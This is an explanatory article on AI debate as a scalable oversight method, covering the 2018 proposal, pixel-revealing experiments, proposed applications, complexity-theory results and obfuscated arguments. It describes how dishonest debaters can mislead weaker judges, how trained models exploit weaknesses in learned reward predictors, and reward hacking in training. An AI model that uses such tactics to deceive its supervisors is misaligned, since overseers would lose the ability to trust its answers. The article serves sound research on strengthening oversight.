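# What AI debate could be used for: proposed applications and what each assumes about judges and debaters

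## What is AI debate, and how was it first tested on images?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI models argue about a question in front of a judge, who is either a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides which of them is right. The judge does not need to be able to answer the question alone, only to tell which of two capable debaters has the better case after they have gone over each other's arguments. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for their supervisors to check unaided.

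In AI research, "debate" can also mean multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a problem and then vote, in the hope of reaching a better answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes the two. The distinction matters because a vote among equals doesn't help a weaker supervisor check a stronger model.

### The problem debate is meant to solve

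Developers train AI models partly on human feedback, and how good that feedback can be depends on the task. Irving and colleagues sort tasks into three levels. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph or steering a robotic gripper to pick up a block, and a model can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks that people can't perform but can judge. Hardly anyone could control a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. People can therefore compare attempts, and the model can learn from their preferences.

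People can neither perform the hardest tasks nor judge whether they were done well. The behaviour may be too complicated to follow, or an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so people rating such work reward whatever looks right. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web announcement of the paper, gives the examples of an AI agent working in computer security and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

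In AI debate, one model answers a question, a second points out flaws in the answer, and the two keep replying to each other until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle. A single round of criticism may not be enough, because the supposed flaw may not be real and the person may be no better able to judge the criticism than the original answer. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero plays the best reply it can find, and the two play on to the end, the novice only has to count the score.

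### The rules and the central claim

The simplest version of the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

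The judge needs to be told what counts as winning, and Irving and colleagues suggest that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing".

"AI safety via debate" uses the question of where to go on vacation as its running example. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument to the point where they really disagree, rather than listing every consideration for and against each place. If Alice gives up on Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

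Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Intuitively, a liar has to keep a story consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that telling the truth as convincingly as possible will be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. They support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, which suggests that a judge of modest ability could settle very hard questions. But they treat the claim itself as an empirical question whose answer may depend on the setting. It could fail, for instance, if people simply keep believing what they believed before the debate.

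In the original proposal, debates take place during training. A model repeatedly argues against a copy of itself, and the judge's verdicts serve as its reward. After training, the model can answer without an opponent or judge because, if training has worked, it has learned to give answers that would survive a debate.

### Guessing digits from a few pixels

In 2018 nobody could test debate with arguments in English, because language models were too weak to argue well. Irving and colleagues also intended debate for models that outperform their judges, and on most tasks the models of the time did worse than people. They avoided both problems by using images. The debaters would see a whole image and the judge only a few pixels of it, so that "thinks better" became "knows more", as Irving and colleagues put it. The full image represented everything a more capable model might understand, and each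 pixel represented one point in an argument.

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise a digit from either four or six of its non-black pixels, picked at random. They then stopped training it and had two debaters, one honest and one lying, take turns revealing a pixel each. Neither could misreport a pixel, so the liar could only choose which true pixels to show. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each debater's moves, trying out 10,000 continuations before every move to see how the judge would respond.

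Suppose the digit is a 5 and the liar argues for a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. The honest debater then reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

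The percentages are the share of images on which the judge chose the correct digit, averaged over which debater went first. Debate helped in every case, but most of the gain depended on making the liar name a digit before the first pixel was shown. Without that commitment, the judge picks among all ten digits and the liar wins if the judge makes any mistake. The liar can start by showing pixels that suggest a 6 and switch to an 8, depending on what the honest debater has shown, so the honest debater has to rule out nine wrong digits with two or three pixels. With the commitment, the honest debater knows which wrong digit to rule out, and the judge compares only the two digits that the debaters have named. The researchers played out all nine wrong digits for each image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked, so the liar never lost just because it chose a bad digit.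 In a debate in words, the opening answers commit the debaters in the same way, which is why Alice can't switch to Hawaii.

Commitment also made the order of play matter less. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. With commitment, it won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

Half of the pixels came from a player trying to help, so some improvement over random pixels is expected. It is more surprising that the opponent did so little harm, since it searched thousands of continuations for the most misleading pixels. But the players could not forge evidence and neither was trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would lead a model towards honesty. *AI safety via debate* also assigned one player to lie, to test whether honesty wins, whereas in the full game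 neither player has to lie. A year later, Kovařík showed how to train an image classifier by debate, on a similarly small scale, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019).

The liar succeeded most often when it claimed a digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The honest debater therefore couldn't disprove a false 8 by showing a gap where an 8 would have ink.

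### Cat or dog?

A second game has people in all three roles. Two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to say which animal it is. The debaters may talk freely and draw rectangles on the judge's blank screen. They may also lie, so the only information the judge can trust is the one real pixel that each debater may reveal during the game.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass with a dog playing behind it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to explain that, and eventually the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Only one pixel can be revealed, but the judge can also rely on any colour Alice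 states that Bob doesn't challenge, because Bob could win immediately by revealing a pixel whose colour she had stated falsely.

OpenAI reported that the honest player tended to win, and that staff usually had to slow down the judge's questions to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie quickly is hard. The games were informal, and there are no figures for them. They also make the method look somewhat better than it is. A judge can settle a dispute about the colour of a spot by checking one pixel, but that won't help if the debaters agree on every colour and disagree about what the picture shows.

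### Knowing more and reasoning better

Later experiments, including ones without images, still used debaters who know more than the judge as a stand-in for debaters who think better. In this hidden-information setting, the debaters see a text or picture that the judge doesn't. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used science fiction stories that the debaters had read, while the judge saw only the short passages they chose to quote. The set-up is convenient because it guarantees that the judge needs the debaters. Its limit, according to Bowman (2023) in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, is that a long enough debate ends up quoting the whole story, and the judge can then read it and ignore the arguments.

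The alternative is a capability gap, where both sides see the same material but the debaters are better at working with it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that experiments should move in this direction, because future AI systems will differ from people in mathematics, logic and many other abilities, not only in access to documents. This distinction affects how to interpret almost any result about debate. If a judge does better because a debater found the right quotation, that doesn't show whether the judge could follow a proof that both can see and recognize a bad step once a debater had pointed to it.

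Debate also needs a baseline for comparison. The usual ones are the judge answering alone and consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single model or person, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions but hears no opponent. Half the time the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which raters who can't tell true from false teach a model merely to sound truthful. Consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede, because a real model wouldn't be wrong exactly half the time. They added a version in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

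### Three uses of a debate

Researchers are still working on the 2018 proposal's idea of using debates to produce a training reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have one model both write solutions to mathematics problems and, in a second role, criticise them. A weaker model judges, and its verdicts are the reward. In this format, called proposer-critic debate, one side gives an answer and the other attacks it instead of defending a rival answer.

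A debate can also help a person make an immediate decision. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about science or technology outside their expertise, before and after reading a debate between two copies of a strong model. Most people who use AI get an answer from one model instead of reading a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept such an answer is in the position of the judge in a consultancy.

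Debate can also test the models that take part. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) designed debates to catch models that have memorised the answers to published exams. One model defends the official answer, another proposes and defends a different one, and the judge sees the question and the arguments but not the answer key. Eleven models each debated every other model in both roles, over 50 questions, and were ranked by number of wins. When Cao and Zhao trained a small Llama model on the test questions, its exam score rose from 50% to 82%, but it did worse in debates.

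Whether debate works for one of these purposes depends partly on what the judge can check, what the debaters know, and whether the honest debater can make its case. The judge could check pixels in the digit game and quotations in the reading experiments, but it is less clear what a judge could check for many real questions. If both debaters share the same mistake, neither will expose it. The honest debater in the digit game sometimes couldn't make its case because there were too few black pixels. Debates between strong models could have a worse problem, the obfuscated argument, which is a false argument made of many plausible steps whose flaw neither debater can find with a feasible amount of effort.

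In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might one day argue that a model trained by debate is safe to use for AI research. They accept that the model will still sometimes be wrong, so they limit the argument to work in which a few mistakes can do only a little damage. When someone relies on a single debate to choose a medical treatment, one mistake could do serious harm.

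## Which uses did the original proposal name?

Irving and colleagues used examples to explain the debate game rather than listing applications for it. They worked through a few examples over several moves, gave others a single sentence, and tested only the image games. The examples range from choosing a holiday to controlling a robot, and the judge's job differs a lot between them.

### Choosing a holiday

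A traveller who asks where to go on vacation and hears only "Alaska" can't tell whether somewhere else would be better. Comparing two places is easier. If the traveller could always rank a pair of destinations correctly, two statements, one from each debater, would be enough to find the best destination. If Alice named anything less than the best, Bob would name somewhere better and win, so Alice could only win by naming the best place.

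Real travellers forget things, or never knew them. In the example, the traveller changes sides after every reply:

| Latest statement | Traveller now prefers | What the traveller is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice suggests Alaska | Alaska | Other places may be better |
| Bob suggests Bali | Bali, which sounds warmer | The passport won't arrive in time |
| Alice points out the passport problem | Alaska | A faster passport service exists |
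| Bob says that expedited service takes only two weeks | Bali | Nothing, unless Alice has a reply |

The traveller might have felt ready to decide after hearing about Bali, and again after hearing about the passport, but was missing something important both times. So the debate ends when a debater gives up, not when the judge feels sure. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points during the debate. If the judge is still going back and forth at the end, the method isn't working.

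Because the debaters follow a single line of argument, they never discuss Bali's nicer beaches or Alaska's warm summers. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, contrasted this with a related method called amplification. In amplification, a person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which climates they like, what flights cost and whether they need a passport, and trained models answer all of them.

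Following a single line of argument is risky if the opponent is weak. As Barnes told Filan, a win is evidence for an answer only if the other side raised the relevant criticisms. If Bob had never heard of expedited service, the debate would have stopped at the passport and the traveller would have gone to Alaska, and nothing in the transcript would have looked wrong. Irving made a similar point in *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. If a debater claims that there are no black swans, and exactly one exists, the claim stands unless the opponent can find it. Two very strong debaters wouldn't have had the conversation about Bali, because Alice would have foreseen Bob's reply about the passport and would probably have said Bali herself.

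The traveller in the example never speaks, although only the traveller knows how much warm weather matters. Irving came to see the traveller's silence as a mistake. He told the Future of Life Institute about an early debate on quantum computing where he argued the honest side. The judge misunderstood how he had framed the question, nobody corrected the misunderstanding, and it made his case harder to win. By 2022, he thought judges need to ask clarifying questions and say what they currently believe (*Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan, 2022).

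### Deciding whether to interview Eve

The hiring example takes up one line of the paper and consists of the question "Should we interview Eve?", her résumé, and links to her past work. Irving and colleagues don't describe the debate that would follow, but the rules imply roughly how it would go. If the debaters disagree, each points to whatever in the file would do most to change the employer's mind. For instance, one might show that the linked work doesn't match its description in the résumé. The debaters have to know the whole file, and the employer has to decide whether that mismatch matters for this job.

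Speaking to the Future of Life Institute about hiring, Irving cited an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name. Employers called back applicants with white-sounding names significantly more often than those with black-sounding names. A debater could warn the employer about this bias and direct attention to education and experience, but a debater could also exploit the bias to win. Irving proposed using such pairs to test debate. Even if nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserves an interview, the debate has failed if the verdict changes with the name.

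### Questions too big to read

Eve's employer could read the whole file with some patience, but other questions involve far too much material for that. One example in the paper is whether a 10-gigapixel (ten-billion-pixel) picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation, the theory that the universe expanded extremely fast just after it began. Another is "What is the best article about cats?", where the material is the whole internet. The debaters have access to everything, while the judge sees only the small parts they reveal, such as a region of the picture or part of a web page.

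In the cat debate, Alice might name an article, and Bob might name a rival and show a passage where Alice's article gets something wrong. The judge only has to compare short passages and never searches the web. The debaters have to know the web well enough that at least one of them would find a better article if there were one. The sky debate is harder because anyone can look at a patch of the picture, but the judge also has to understand what it implies about the early universe. The debaters would have to explain the physics in steps that the judge can follow. The evidence may also be a statistical pattern across the whole picture, which no single patch would show. Irving and colleagues concede that even simple statistical questions require longer debates.

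Revealing extracts works only if the debaters can't fake them. The paper's example is a coin toss in which Alice says heads and Bob says tails. If nobody uncovers the coin, nothing either of them says can favour the one telling the truth. If either debater can uncover it, the liar is certain to lose. The honest debater may not have to uncover it, just as a player in the cat-or-dog game could state a pixel's colour and rely on the opponent not to challenge it. The debaters therefore need to show the judge little, but whoever runs the debate has to guarantee that what they show is real.

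Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built such a guarantee for text from the web. Their model, GopherCite, answered questions and backed each answer with a quotation from a page found through Google, and the software allowed only exact quotations. Irving, a co-author, told Filan that the work was partly meant to give future debates more facts to end on, since there aren't many useful facts that everybody already knows.

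GopherCite had no opponent, and some of its mistakes suggest that one could have helped. When the researchers asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quotation was genuine, and raters accepted that it supported the answer. On a set of questions chosen to draw false answers from language models, raters found 59.3% of one version's answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.4% truthful.

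Menick and colleagues suggest that an opposing debater could answer a misleading quotation with other quotations. If one debater cites a study, the other could cite failed attempts to replicate it. An opponent could also help with negative claims. No short quotation proves that no US president was ever an AI researcher, but it is reasonable to accept the claim if an opponent looks for a counterexample and can't find one. The claim that Red Bull makes people grow wings is harder to rebut with quotations, because hardly anyone has written a page explaining that it doesn't. An honest debater who could only quote might have nothing to quote, and would need permission to appeal to common sense.

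### Answers too big to read

Sometimes the answer itself is too long for the judge to read. The original proposal gives the example of a request for a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, the policy in which a central bank buys bonds to lower long-term interest rates. Long reports are still a standard example of work that people can't grade reliably, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) uses reports on public policy and scientific experiments to make the same point.

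Each debater writes a full report at the start and then shows the judge short passages from either report. If one report would have bad consequences, the opposing debater can warn the judge without revealing most of the text. Irving explained to the Future of Life Institute why one debate is enough, using a book as the example. Debating a 100,000-word book one word at a time would be far too much work, so each debater writes a whole book and they hold a single debate about which is better. If a 300-page book has a subtle, malicious argument buried in the middle, the opponent only has to point to it. The best opening move is therefore to write the best possible book.

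The judge has to decide how much one bad passage counts against a whole report. This is easy if the passage is malicious, but much harder if both reports contain ordinary mistakes, as any 100 pages on monetary policy probably would. A report can also be bad because of its omissions or organisation, which short extracts don't show well.

Irving later chose summarisation as a research task, partly because checking a summary seemed to require only the original article. But the best summaries also explain jargon, and some convert currencies, as he told Filan. To check such additions, a judge also needs extracts from other sources.

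### Playing Go

Go is mainly an analogy in the proposal, but it also fits the rules of debate exactly. The question is whether the first player can win, and the debaters' statements are moves. The judge only has to count the score and check that each move is legal, which doesn't require following the game as a whole. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game can guess that the winner is the better player. The professionals help by playing only the moves that matter out of a huge number of bad ones.

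The holiday, hiring and report examples have no equivalent of the final score. A traveller who has heard about the expedited passport service still has to decide whether Bali is worth the extra trouble.

### Replacing most of the human verdicts

Training a model by debate could take far more debates than people have time to judge. Irving and colleagues therefore propose training a separate model to predict what a person would decide and using it to judge most of the debates. The method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which programs learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did, and about an hour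 of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

People would judge a sample of the debate transcripts, and the learned judge would decide the rest. Developers could show some debates to both and measure how often they agree. Using the learned judge saves a lot of human time but adds assumptions, including that judging requires less ability than debating. Otherwise, developers would need to build a trustworthy judge with human-level abilities before they could use debate to train anything. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he considered this problem unresolved. He hoped that checking whether one statement is consistent with the next would be easier than following a long chain of reasoning.

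The learned judge also has to keep agreeing with people as the debaters improve and their arguments change. Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting comparisons during training to stop the programs from exploiting weaknesses in the predictor, and Barnes agreed with Filan that a learned judge of debates would need similar updates. A judge that agreed perfectly with people could still give wrong verdicts, since an exact copy of a biased employer would be just as biased about Eve.

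AI companies already train models using critiques written by AI, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (Reed, 2026). Irving worries in that interview that all the evidence on companies' alignment methods comes from models still below human level in important respects.

### Admitting ignorance

Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take too long to argue. To discourage bluffing, Irving and colleagues would tell judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. If admitting ignorance were enough, a debater could win on any question by claiming not to know the answer. In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare confidently. To beat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge doesn't think is offset by some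 quite different advantage of Alaska.

Suppose a debate about a board game allows 100 moves, and Alice says that the game would go on too long to settle. The debaters can test her claim by playing, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob succeeds, the question was answerable; otherwise, Alice was right that the debate couldn't resolve it.

Judges could be too generous or too strict with this rule. Developers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice a debater who answers confidently when it should admit ignorance, if the opponent can't show that the confidence is misplaced.

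GopherCite's results give some idea of how much abstaining can help. When the model declined to answer the third of questions on which it was least confident, the share of its remaining answers that raters found plausible and supported rose from 80% to 90% on factual questions and from 67% to 80% on questions that asked for an explanation. But Menick and colleagues had the model abstain whenever a learned score fell below a fixed threshold, so it never had to persuade a judge that a question was too hard.

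### The uses side by side

The 2018 paper and announcement also mention checking a proof thousands of pages long, answering moral questions, and supervising robots and computer-security agents. Irving and colleagues stated only some of the requirements below; the others follow from how the game works.

| Task | What the judge must be able to do | What the debaters must know or show |
|---|---|---|
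| Choose a holiday | Compare two destinations after hearing about a hidden problem | Practical obstacles and ways around them |
| Decide whether to interview Eve | Weigh a specific strength or weakness without being swayed by her name | Her whole file, and the parts that matter most |
| Decide whether a picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation | Follow an explanation of what a small region implies | The full picture and the physics, with authentic regions of the picture |
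| Find the best article about cats | Compare short passages | The competing articles, with authentic extracts |
| Write a 100-page report on quantitative easing | Decide how much a bad passage counts against a report | Both full reports, and where the worst passages are |
| Decide who wins a game of Go | Check that moves are legal and count the score | Strong moves, played to the end |
| Check a very long proof | Check one small inference, even if it contains unfamiliar terms | Where the first mistake is |
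| Answer a moral or fairness question | Change a mistaken first opinion in response to a good argument | Considerations that the judge has missed, including the judge's own biases |
| Choose a robot's actions | Compare two possible next actions, in a new debate for each step | What has happened so far and what each action would lead to |
| Supervise a computer-security agent | Recognise a harmful action once a debater has explained it | What the action would do, with authentic records from the system |

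## Which tasks can a debate reduce to something a person can check?

The tasks in the original proposal have little in common except that a person can't check them without help. Irving and colleagues had a mathematical reason to think one method might suit them all. They imagined a simple algorithm judging the debate instead of a person, and worked out which problems two perfect debaters could settle with that judge.

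### From checking answers to judging debates

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the length of the question. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists count such algorithms as feasible, unlike ones whose steps double with every extra symbol. In the mathematical version of debate, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, H, that reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs "true" or "false". The debaters have unlimited computing power. The more they may say, the harder the problems that H can settle:

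| Statements before the verdict | Alice, who argues for "true", wins if | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) is true | P |
| One, by Alice | There is an x that makes H(q, x) true | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | There is an x that makes H(q, x, y) true for every reply y | Σ₂P |
| Many, taking turns | There is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, that makes H true | PSPACE |

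The judge can solve problems in P without help. NP adds problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, such as sudoku on a very large grid. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, as long as the description of the system at any one moment stays short.

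Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved that it is even larger than P. The closest recent progress concerns VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, and that theorists had long considered it a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP.

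### Counting primes by halving

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can settle a question the judge could never work through. There are 6 primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are 7. She has to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong. They then repeat this for that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | True counts | Bob disputes |
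|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 below 8, 3 from 8 to 15 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, and at the end checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. Once she gave a wrong total, she could not avoid losing, because when two parts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong. She could have counted the extra prime in a different part, but Bob would have chosen that part instead. If she had given the correct total, 6, he would have had no false half to choose.

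Four halvings reduce 16 numbers to one, and n halvings do the same for 2ⁿ numbers. With 2¹⁰⁰ numbers (more than a million trillion trillion), the judge does 100 additions and tests one number.

Bob's job doesn't shrink in the same way, because he has to know which half is wrong every time. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps for numbers of n binary digits, so no computer could finish when n is 1,000. This difficulty doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

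### What the theorem implies for human judges

The theorem, which Irving and colleagues describe as an analogy, makes it plausible that the models and their training, rather than the judge's own ability, limit what a debate can settle. But the proof lets the designer choose a judge to suit each problem, whereas a human judge has a fixed set of abilities and biases. Irving and colleagues suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and leave it to experiments to show whether people reach it.

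The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which analyses a person questioning a single model, points out that each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a person gets each small check right 99% of the time, independently of the others. All five checks in the debate about 16 numbers would be right 95% of the time, but all 101 checks for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would be right only 36% of the time. A computer could do the additions, but not most of the judgements that people would make in a real debate.

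Some evidence suggests that small checks are harder for people than they look. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments that Saunders and colleagues ran in 2020, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. They could catch some invalid arguments this way, but judges disagreed widely about individual steps and the combined verdict was unreliable. In theory, a judge loses nothing by seeing only a few statements at a time, just as a novice can referee Go move by move.

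### Tasks that don't split neatly

Some tasks, such as simulations with random steps, cause trouble even for a judge who makes no mistakes. Suppose Alice has to report a typical result of 100 coin tosses and reports 100 heads. Heads is a plausible result for any single toss, so Bob can't find a false step by repeatedly halving the sequence. He can win in this case by counting the heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always a number that shows a result is atypical.

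The 2018 paper considered fixing the random numbers in advance, which would make the simulation predictable and bring it back under the theorem. But the debaters would then have to work out the exact result, which is probably beyond any model if the system is chaotic. Bob could also present another plausible result that points to a different decision, but a dishonest debater could do the same to discredit a reasonable simulation. The paper left this problem open.

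Conclusions that rest on a lot of weak evidence are difficult for a different reason. A debate follows one line of argument, but each study or witness may matter little on its own. Alice could summarise all the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of her summary. This works well if the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, as the primes did, but it may not work if they interact. Debaters may also have to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. Even a simple average over a large data set needs several rounds of debate, in which the debaters compute averages for smaller and smaller groups. They must also describe those groups in a way the judge can understand.

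The judge may also lack the concepts used in a debate, but can sometimes still tell who is right. One of the paper's examples comes from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice then denies that the free functor is unique. Someone who doesn't know what these terms mean can still see that she is wrong. But much expert reasoning uses concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to rules like these. A debater who relied on such a concept would first have to convince the judge that it was sound, which might be impossible.

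### Doubly-efficient debate

Under the 2018 theorem, an honest debater might have to search through every possible answer to win, which no real model could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents rules that let the honest debater win with little more computation than solving the problem takes. They work even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both have a feasible amount of work.

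In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole solution and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If some steps call for human judgement, the debaters predict what people would say about each of those steps, but the judge asks real people only about the disputed one, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the solution.

The paper's own example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher gives the model these instructions:

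1. Search the literature for studies.
2. Discard any with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results using a standard statistical model.
4. Measure why the studies differ.

Alice carries out the instructions and records everything relevant, such as the passages that led her to include or exclude each study. Suppose she excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who say it does is close enough to 75%; otherwise Bob wins. In a variant, Alice also proposes the plan and argues that it is a good one.

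These rules also cover the random simulation. When a step depends on chance, Alice states the probabilities, and each debater contributes a random number without seeing the other's. The two numbers together decide what happens, so Alice can't choose 100 heads. But the honest debater has to go through the simulation step by step, so the method doesn't work for the exponentially long simulations in the 2018 theorem.

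When people's judgements vary, the guarantee holds only if the result is not too sensitive to them. If the probability of each judgement shifts by no more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by no more than K times that amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a population answering a yes-or-no question. A few wrong answers hardly change the share of people who say "yes", but a single wrong answer changes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, so no debate could reliably settle whether that number is odd or even.

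The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, but not with the length of the task. With the constants in the published protocol, though, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million sampled judgements even when K is 1. Those constants only have to make the proof work, and a real experiment would presumably use far fewer judgements and give up the formal guarantee.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* opens with the task of drafting a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A contract fits the simple version of the rules, in which everyone would give the same verdict on every clause, but it fits poorly with the version in which judgements vary, because if all 1,000 clauses have to be sound, small errors in judging each one can add up to a large error about the contract.

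The human judgements also define what counts as correct, so the protocol can't detect a mistake that people make systematically. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether a single model could prove its work correct without an opponent on tasks that depend on human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reports that such proofs exist if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the judgements were wrong, or if the judgements have a special algebraic structure.

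The biggest restriction is that Alice has to write everything out. A model may reach a correct answer through a short chain of reasoning that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can judge may be too long for the model to feasibly produce.

### Obfuscated arguments

The alternative is to go back to splitting a claim into parts and exploring only the disputed part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a debate about a large change to a computer program. Bob, the reviewer, says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step. Bob says one step calls a library (a collection of ready-made code) that doesn't behave as she claims. Alice cites the documentation. Bob replies that the documentation describes a different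 version from the one in use. The judge looks up the version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

This debate ends well because Bob knows where the bug is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can happen when a debater doesn't know where the flaw is. The researchers ran debates between people, with human judges, on physics questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At first, dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what their words meant, so the researchers made the rules stricter. One rule let a debater question a copy of the opponent that didn't know which part of the argument the debate had gone on to explore.

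The stricter rules didn't help against obfuscated arguments, in which only a few of the many steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. Finding them is far harder than running the test. Bob faced the same difficulty when counting primes among very large numbers.

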